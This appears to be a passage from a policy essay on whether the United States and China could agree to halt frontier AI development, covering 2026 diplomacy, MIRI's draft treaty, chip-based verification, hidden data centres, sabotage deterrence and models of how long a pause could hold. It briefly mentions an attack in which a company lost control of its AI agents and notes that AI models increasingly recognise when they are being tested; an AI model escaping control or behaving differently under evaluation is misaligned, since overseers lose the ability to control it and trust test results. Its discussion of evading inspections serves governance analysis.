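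Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global institutions to constrain it. He offered to share the technology's benefits with allies and partners. The day before, President Trump had said the United States would reject efforts to control AI while trying to win the race with China, according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

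This refusal matters more than most countries' would because the United States has many of the leading developers and, as a permanent member of the Council, can veto any binding resolution. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was not leading global discussions on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet". The UN may still be useful for setting standards, but a binding limit on the leading developers would need American support.

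### The US-China talks

The United States has been more willing to talk to China directly. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington the day after the Security Council session and agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not for AI that far exceeds human beings. The White House said both governments had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), still uses "artificial intelligence".

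Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. That could matter a great deal in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where a government might not want to admit that a company had lost control of its agents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued its new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

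Some have compared the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline didn't limit weapons, but less than two months later the two governments signed a treaty with Britain banning most nuclear tests. They had been negotiating a test ban for years, so the hotline probably didn't produce the treaty. Still, the two agreements show that bitter rivals who start by managing accidents can go on to accept limits.

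Before the November summit, Bessent described a somewhat broader purpose for the AI dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This exchange may be the most useful part of the dialogue for anyone who wants a halt, because if American and Chinese evaluators ran similar tests and found similar dangers, their governments might agree about the risk.

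Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The clearest result on AI was an agreement about its military use. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start major military operations by itself. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. The pledge would also do nothing to block transformative AI, because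 it restricts how armed forces use AI but does not limit the capabilities of the AI that companies build.

The two governments also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They did not settle their dispute over chips. Three days before the meeting, the U.S. Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. George Chen, a consultant quoted in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), thought progress would be much easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

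These talks are a long way from an agreement to hold back. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The talks could still make a later agreement easier if they give each government more reason to expect the other to hold back.

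### What China says it wants

China's official statements support international rules for AI and oppose American attempts to keep the technology from China. According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the September talks, Xi said that the two countries might compete over AI but could "cooperate even more". He wanted them to draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", and to work together to prevent the misuse of AI. He also said AI must stay under human control. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the official account of the Shenzhen meeting published by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, repeats that demand and adds that both countries should prevent AI's security risks.

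Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, gave more detail at the Security Council session in September. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI's risks. On military AI, he wanted countries to avoid an arms race and ensure that people always make the final decision. He asked for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a stronger voice for developing countries, and invited more states to join the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, an intergovernmental body China had proposed.

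Fu also told the Council that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, and he criticised "exclusive" groups that force others to take sides. He encouraged open-source development, in which companies publish their models for anyone to use and modify. In November he warned the Council against stretching the idea of national security too far and "erecting technological barriers", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

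In Xinhua's reports of his two speeches, Fu proposes neither a halt nor a limit on how capable AI may become. Two of his demands would also make a halt harder to design, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has published it, and most plans for a halt rely on controlling chips, the kind of barrier he opposes. China would probably want relief from American chip controls, or at least equal treatment under any new ones, before it agreed to a limit.

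These statements are weak evidence that China would accept a restriction that required sacrifices. A country that is behind in chips benefits if the leader shares its technology, whether or not its government fears AI. "Human control" could also mean many things, including control by the Chinese Communist Party.

They still matter to the race argument because they do not support a confident claim that China would refuse. In the autumn of 2026, the United States publicly rejected a pause and new global institutions, while China asked for more cooperation. A Chinese official could cite Kratsios to argue that the United States would not stop if China did.

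The United States could find out more about whether China would hold back by offering to accept a strict limit if China accepted the same one. If China refused, the United States could carry on and would have lost little, so the race argument is a weak objection to making this offer, though it is a strong objection to stopping alone. If China agreed, both countries would need a way to check that the other was complying.

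### A coalition that leaves some states out

An agreement between the United States and China would leave out most of the world, at least at first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the treaty for a worldwide halt, accepts this is a serious problem. It believes a single misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, so one reckless project in a country outside the agreement could lead to that outcome even if every member held back.

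MIRI describes several ways outsiders could weaken an agreement well before that point. Members might secretly move their research to countries without inspections. Researchers might emigrate, and even a few could make a difference because few people can advance the most capable AI. Companies outside the agreement would avoid compliance costs and could undercut members' companies, which would then lobby their governments to leave. Members would also have to pay to monitor outsiders, and this burden would be heaviest at the start, when few members would share it.

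MIRI's main answer is that most countries can't get enough chips without the coalition's help. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Three American and Korean companies dominate the market for the memory these chips need. China is trying to reproduce each step but is making slow progress. MIRI thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies joined, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to make the most advanced AI hardware, and outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

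The coalition would also try to persuade outsiders to join. Members would get access to its supervised computing clusters for beneficial uses, and it would give poorer countries technical help and cover some of their costs. Countries that stayed out would face bans on their AI services and restrictions on the materials they need. If one of them moved towards superintelligence anyway, the coalition could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling that country's hardware.

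This plan seems plausible against a small country with few chips, but MIRI's historical examples are less reassuring. It cites North Korea, which faced crippling sanctions after leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iran, whose nuclear programme rivals have repeatedly sabotaged. North Korea built the bomb anyway. The world has survived that failure, but MIRI argues it would not survive a comparable one with superintelligence.

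The plan is also much weaker if the United States or China stays out. Each has large numbers of chips, its own leading developers and nuclear weapons, so an attack on its data centres could start a war far worse than the accident the attack was meant to prevent. MIRI therefore treats both countries as necessary members. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that countries might restrain one another without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. Carlsmith thinks this looks dangerously unstable, partly because it would stop working if a country learned to defend its projects.

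Amodei proposed a different kind of coalition in 2024. As Carlsmith describes it, an "entente" of democracies, presumably led by the United States, would use both rewards and pressure to bring other countries into a global system for governing AI. According to Amodei's essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, the democracies would first have to secure a lead by developing AI quickly and limiting their rivals' access to chips.

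The entente therefore begins with a race. Its members might later use their lead to slow down together. They could also offer China a share of the benefits, which, judging by the game above, would reduce the trust China needs before it holds back. But as long as China stayed outside the entente, the democracies could delay transformative AI only until China caught up.

If the democracies announce that they intend to win first and set the rules afterwards, Chinese leaders will have a strong reason to speed up. Fu's complaints about exclusive groups suggest they would describe the democracies' coalition as one. An overwhelming lead might instead persuade them to accept the coalition's terms, since they would have little chance of winning. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how large the lead is and whether the terms would leave China secure. A separate objection to slowing down is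 that democracies may be unwilling to risk losing their lead to an authoritarian state.

By September 2026, Amodei was asking for something closer to mutual restraint, since his pacing plan also seeks agreements with authoritarian governments. But he still warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, which he said would create a "significant national security risk". He now wants democracies to slow down before they have won, which will be hard to sustain unless China slows down too.

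## Checking and enforcing an international halt

If the United States and China agreed to stop, each would want proof that the other had stopped, and a way to respond if it had not. Most plans for providing that proof rely on tracking AI chips.

### Why plans for a halt start with chips

Compute is much harder to hide or copy than the other two inputs to AI progress, algorithms and data. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why governments can control it more easily. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can detect. Suppliers can refuse to sell the chips. Regulators can count the operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

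The small number of chip suppliers would also make a halt easier to check. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's treaty plans, suggests that about three factories in the world make the main processors for AI chips. That figure is speculative, but if it is roughly right, inspectors could start tracking nearly every new AI chip at just a few factories.

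A treaty would ideally limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so inspectors could not check such a limit in advance. They could check a limit on compute in advance, but compute is only a rough proxy for danger, and better algorithms steadily reduce the compute that a given ability requires.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty article by article. The paper defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much more progress it would take to produce such a system, the draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build one.

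Any country could join, but the United States and China would be in charge. They would form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. Each could also veto decisions by the technical body that does the daily work. Other powerful states might join the council later. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, could accept inspections without formally becoming a member, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

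The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must first show inspectors its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10²², training needs no approval.
- For models that already exist, further training above 10²³ operations is forbidden.

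People could go on using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, medicine or self-driving cars.

The main limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and because they expect algorithms to improve. Other plans allow much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, one of which sets its ban at 10²⁵ operations and two at 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's figure.

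Within 120 days, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. If they couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory it couldn't monitor would have to stop making them.

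Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because of how long cheating would take. Under favourable conditions, that many chips would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore avoid the approval process but would find it impractical to break the main limit.

Under MIRI's draft, a member that suspected a secret site could ask for a "challenge inspection". The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval, up to 20 times a year. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory, though a refusal would look like evidence of guilt. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no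 country has ever requested one under that treaty. MIRI's draft relies instead on permanent inspectors at declared sites and on each government's own spies and satellites.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft agreement would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets. They describe many of their numbers as guesses and say the political will to adopt the agreement does not yet exist.

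Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their draft treaty would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but one of their assumptions has since weakened. They were willing to leave existing models in use because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. The recursive self-improvement that Amodei warned of in September 2026 suggests that this has changed. They accept that once models can do a substantial part of AI research, a treaty has to control how people use them as well as how they train them, which requires more invasive checks. An agreement signed now would probably have to be stricter than their draft.

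### What inspectors could do now

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the ways in which one country could check another's AI development. It finds that the vast majority need years of research before they can be used, but that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. The table combines estimates from both sources for some of the main methods.

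| Method | What it would show or prevent | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Whether declared chips are still there | Now, if the host allows access |
| Cloud companies' records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Now, but not for private data centres |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Prevents efficient large-scale training | Probably soon, with minor changes to existing equipment |
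| Repeating samples of declared work | Whether the owner described the work truthfully | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| A secure processor added to each chip | Whether the chip is doing what its owner declared | Less than two years to design and test one version |
| Operation counters built into chips | How much computing each chip has done | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more to spread |

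Limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips is one of the more promising ways to enforce a halt. When many chips train a model together, they must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips that run a finished model can work in small groups that share little data with each other. Slower connections between groups would therefore make large training runs very inefficient but leave ordinary use mostly unaffected. This method would work less well if developers found ways to train with less communication.

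Automated monitoring is harder to rely on. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measures such as power use and network traffic. But the operators in those tests cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators trying to disguise their work. Ansari thinks a treaty should aim for equipment that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because tamper-proof equipment is probably unachievable.

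The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, is more hopeful. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes would install monitoring hardware in data centres and build a jointly verified data centre to check sensitive work without revealing it. They expect compliance to be much harder to verify for AI in mobile devices, especially weapons. The field is small, and Aaron Scher of MIRI co-wrote the Oxford report, the survey and the draft treaty, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

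Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that governments need no new technology to check a halt. Under their "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around the buildings, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. The companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes. With this much access, inspectors could enforce more specific rules than a limit on compute, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research without human involvement. As a precedent, Choussat and Khoja cite the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads by hand at each other's bases for more than two decades.

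This convincingly answers anyone who thinks a halt has to wait for better chips. It would still be a big job, as METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face showed. The warhead comparison is also too favourable because, unlike counting warheads, reading a company's code may teach an inspector how to build what is being inspected.

Governments could test verification methods on the smaller problem of enforcing chip export controls before a treaty depends on them. The United States already restricts chip exports, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests ways to check where the chips have gone, including video tours directed by an auditor and short-notice requests for a buyer to send chips back. These checks would be useful even without a treaty.

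### Secret data centres

Even perfect inspections of declared sites would not reveal undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory think governments could probably control declared chips and track new ones from the factory. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls.

Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research group that has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch has identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, but it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work. By that estimate, a secret project could have at most about a million chips, which would still be enough for an enormous data centre.

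Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones are hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial buildings. This estimate comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide data centres with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

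The next table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to perform 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations, and how easy they would be to detect. The times to 10²⁴ and the ease of detection come from Scher and colleagues. The times to 10²⁷, the higher limit in two of the other proposals, assume the same speed.

| Size of cluster | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations | How easy to find |
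|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 4 months | Easy |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 3 years | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 32 years | Unclear |
| 100 H100s | 4 months | 320 years | Difficult |

A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could break MIRI's limit in little more than a day, but a model just above the limit would be no larger than many that companies had trained by 2025. The same cluster would need about three years to reach 10²⁷ operations, and an informant or a spy might expose it during that time. The low limit therefore gives the other members time to discover a violation before it becomes dangerous, though that time will shrink as algorithms improve.

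### Why research is harder to check than chips

If a treaty limited only chips, researchers could keep finding ways to get more from them. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, allow training outside monitored sites or produce better AI chips. In the 2025 talk, Scher called verifying this ban one of the plan's weak points.

His June 2026 paper cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. MIRI's draft would let anyone own twice that much without monitoring. Inspectors could find every large data centre in the world and still miss this kind of research, which in that respect is more like the Soviet Union's hidden biological weapons programme than a nuclear reactor.

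Several facts would make the inspectors' job easier. Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which are worth pursuing. Few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Most people and companies also obey the law, and Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative.

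Automation could remove much of this advantage. A secret project that employs hundreds of researchers has hundreds of possible informants, but one in which AI systems do the research might need little more than chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest challenge for a research ban too.

The paper lists 28 measures that might help. The most promising against secret projects are ordinary intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers, including asylum for their families. Governments could also pay informants. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At companies that have declared their work, AI systems could check all the code and report only suspected violations to inspectors, and full-time auditors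 could work on site, as they do at American nuclear plants. Scher acknowledges that some of the other measures, such as lie detectors and monitoring software on researchers' computers, could also be used for repression.

Inspectors could also check every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A team that had made a discovery in secret would want a large cluster to exploit it, and inspectors would be monitoring most large clusters. This check would fail only if the team also had a large secret data centre. Scher is still unsure how easy a research ban would be to verify, and this caution seems right because many of the 28 measures are still only ideas.

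### Sanctions, sabotage and the risk of war

Under MIRI's draft, a country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take the same steps against it as against non-members, up to bombing data centres.

The milder penalties may work too slowly. Export controls stop a country from getting new chips but don't take away the ones it has, and sanctions can take years to change a government's policy. A country that expelled the inspectors from its largest data centres could start a forbidden training run almost immediately. The draft requires a withdrawing country to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its large clusters, but a government that has decided to race may not comply.

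Scher and colleagues mention several ways to make a sudden break less dangerous, though they left them out of the draft. The United States and China could install off-switches in each other's data centres, build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their permission, or put important data centres in third countries. Carlsmith mentions a related idea, designing data centres so that rivals could easily attack them if cooperation broke down. All of these measures would give a country's rivals power over part of its economy, so governments would accept them only if they were very worried about AI.

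Others would rely on threats without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence they called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and moving on to physical attacks on data centres if necessary. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter any state from trying. Choussat and Khoja, who also work at the Center for AI Safety, suggest sabotage and export controls as a fallback if China or the United States refuses inspections.

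Attacking another country's data centres could start a war. An attack is only useful before the AI is finished, when the evidence is likely to be uncertain. The country under attack may also doubt that the attacker will stop at data centres. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Choussat and Khoja themselves warn that sabotage and retaliation could spiral into a broader conflict.

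To reduce this danger, MIRI's draft has members promise not to treat a limited strike as an act of aggression. A nuclear power seems very unlikely to keep this promise while another country bombs its data centres, and countries outside the agreement would not have made it. The draft also lets any member attack on its own judgement, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. The United States or China could presumably veto any criticism of its own attack.

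Force is therefore a plausible threat mainly against weaker countries. Between the United States and China, the more credible penalty is that if one resumes development, the other will too. That could be enough in a stag hunt, if each could detect cheating early enough to catch up.

### Approving a model without learning its secrets

Inspectors enforcing a simple halt only need to check that certain activities are not happening. Under conditional approval, they have to decide whether a new model is safe, which means testing it and perhaps studying how its developer trained it. A rival country could use that knowledge to build its own model.

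The problem already arises in MIRI's draft, which requires developers to show American and Chinese inspectors the code and data for any run above 10²² operations. The draft bars inspectors from taking away files or storage devices, but a valuable idea about algorithms may be short enough to memorise. It limits the damage by allowing only techniques on the approved list, so inspectors would see few new ideas. This would not help with approving a new frontier model, which would probably depend on its developer's secret methods.

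Better hardware might help. Scher and Thiergart describe secure areas within chips that run only programs both countries have approved and hide everything else. Evaluators could test a model there without being able to copy it, and the developer would not see the test questions. The hardware would also need to prove that the developer later used the same model that had passed the test. Simple versions may be available soon, but existing chips might not withstand an attack by a determined government. Secure hardware also would not improve the tests, and AI models are increasingly able to recognise when someone is testing them.

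Choussat and Khoja think governments worry too much about secrecy, since employees already change jobs, publish research and talk to each other, and foreign spies can probably steal much of the rest. In their view, inspections would reveal little that a rival could not get anyway. They may be right about commercial secrets, but if methods leak this easily, a secret project could also start with the best ones. A government that tolerates some theft may still refuse to give a rival's inspectors open access, especially where its armed forces use the same models.

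The draft allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive military and intelligence sites. Neither government would be likely to sign without this concession, but those sites are where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project. Alternatively, each country could test its own models by agreed methods, perhaps ones exchanged in the dialogue Bessent described, and share only the results. That would protect more secrets, but each country would have to trust the other to report a bad result.

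## How long a limit on computing power could hold

Even a perfectly enforced limit on compute would restrain AI less each year. Developers keep finding better methods and better data, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. If everyone else had stopped improving the most capable models, a secret project could therefore catch up with them without acquiring more chips.

### How fast an outsider catches up

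Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, who looked at models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Suppose the leading developer halts and an outsider with a fraction *f* of its compute carries on. If the compute needed halves every *h* months, the outsider reaches the leader's level after *t* months, where

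*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*f*).

An outsider with 10% of the leader's compute has to make up a factor of ten, which takes about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months. An outsider with 1% needs 6.6 halvings, or 53 months.

Ten per cent is plausible. *The Closing Window* suggests that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a government hiding that many. The formula also assumes that the outsider gets no more chips. If its stock doubled every year, the 27 months would fall to 16.

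On the other hand, an outsider matching the best models built before the halt is not yet a disaster, since everyone else is already using models that capable. The danger the halt is meant to prevent comes when the outsider builds more capable ones.

Most newer estimates suggest faster progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The evidence is poor, partly because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use. For instance, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier model's capabilities with less compute. According to Epoch AI, this method gave a central estimate of tenfold a year, but individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold.

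MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly later developers match an existing capability. It estimates the rate at 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged. A commenter on the paper objected that the method looked unreliable, because its detailed results ranged from just over 1 to more than 19,000, and that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. The commenter still agreed that threefold a year was too low.

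Followers may progress faster than leaders because they know the goal is achievable and can use distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. A secret project could distill any model that a treaty left in use. Distillation helps much less in surpassing the best existing model, so the project would probably slow down after it caught up.

The table applies the formula to several rates.

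| Fall in the compute needed | Halving time | Outsider with 10% | Outsider with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the historical pace | 24 months | 80 months | 159 months |
| Twofold a year (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 12 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| Historical pace (Ho and colleagues) | 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| Tenfold a year (Epoch AI's best guess) | 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
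| Fiftyfold a year (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 2.1 months | 7 months | 14 months |

### Whether research would slow down or speed up

Carlsmith expects that a halt would slow progress if it left fewer people working on AI capabilities, with less compute for experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives this some support. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. If progress usually works this way, an outsider with a small, fixed stock of chips would fall well short of the historical pace.

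However, the experiments behind this finding used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10²³. Epoch AI also points out that models had recently improved a lot without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

Peter Barnett of MIRI (not Matthew Barnett of Mechanize) is more pessimistic about compute limits. His 2025 paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that half of them needed no more than eight H100s. Half would also have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow such research dramatically.

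Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery like that could undermine a treaty with little warning.

AI that does research could speed up progress far beyond anything in the historical record. Epoch AI's essay doubts that automation would lead to runaway progress, because researchers would run short of compute, but still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement within a year. At that rate, an outsider with 10% of the leader's compute would catch up in about ten weeks. A secret project might not manage that rate with so few chips, but it could still catch up at a slower one.

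A halt would therefore be easier to enforce before a model that can automate research exists. After that, a treaty has to control the model's use as well as new training. *The Closing Window* points out that this would mean monitoring even small clusters, since a few chips are enough to run such a model. It adds that no known method lets a developer prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.

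### Gan's model of an agreement

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two rival countries would both want to keep a pause. Gan's model assumes that capabilities stay frozen on both sides while chips accumulate. This is nearly the opposite of Carlsmith's example, in which methods improve while the outsider's chips stay the same.

In a two-country scenario, one country is six months ahead of the other. They agree to stop for 36 months at about the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, but both continue their safety research. Compute doubles every six months, but because of diminishing returns, each country's research capacity doubles only once a year.

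The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which is called diffusion. Diffusion closes about 11% of the gap between them each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, and it must close the last part of the gap through its own research, which is much slower.

A simplified version of the model, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, shows the effect. Let *u* be the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. Then

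catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*.

When *u* is close to zero, the ratio is about 1 and a six-month lead lasts six months. When *u* is about 3.9, the ratio is 2 and the same lead lasts a year, the figure Gan uses.

The follower would need a year to catch up if it started cheating on the first day of the pause. If it waited, it would have more chips and could catch up faster. It would need 8.6 months after 12 months of compliance and 5.7 months after 24, although the visible gap between the two countries would not have changed. The leader would therefore have less time to discover a violation and respond as the pause went on.

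Whether the agreement survives depends on the cost of catching a cheat within that time. Gan assigns each outcome a value for each country:

- 3.2 for cheating without being caught in time;
- 2.5 for a pause that both countries keep;
- 1.0 for an open race, which is also what follows if a country catches its rival in time and restarts;
- 0.6 for holding back while the rival advances.

Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. The less time there is to catch a cheater, the more monitoring this takes. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from a pause over a race. At the cost Gan assumes, both countries will pay for enough monitoring only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months. After month 18.9 it takes less than that, and at least one country would rather race than pay for the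 monitoring.

| Version of Gan's example | Last month in which both countries would still agree |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower's time to respond to cheating by the leader also shrinks as chips accumulate | 12.4 |
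| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

The main example assumes the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time also shrinks as chips accumulate, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4.

With cheaper monitoring, the agreement in effect lasts the full 36 months of the pause. The figure of 31.8 months is the point after which a cheat could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart, not the point at which the agreement breaks down.

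Gan chose the values and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and says there is no evidence to guide some of these choices. The results also depend on the assumption that a temporary lead is worth having. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. If all that matters is who gets there first, the follower has little reason to cheat.

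How long a limit could hold also depends on how dangerous a race would be. In the scenario behind the model, an open race has an 80% risk of catastrophe. A leader that believed this would rather wait than restart after catching someone cheating, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the agreement becomes workable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

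The precise months are therefore a poor guide to any real treaty. The more useful result is that a growing stock of chips weakens an agreement even if nobody breaks it. If the follower's research capacity did not grow, then in Gan's equations it would need as long to catch up in month 24 as in month 1.

### The overhang argument

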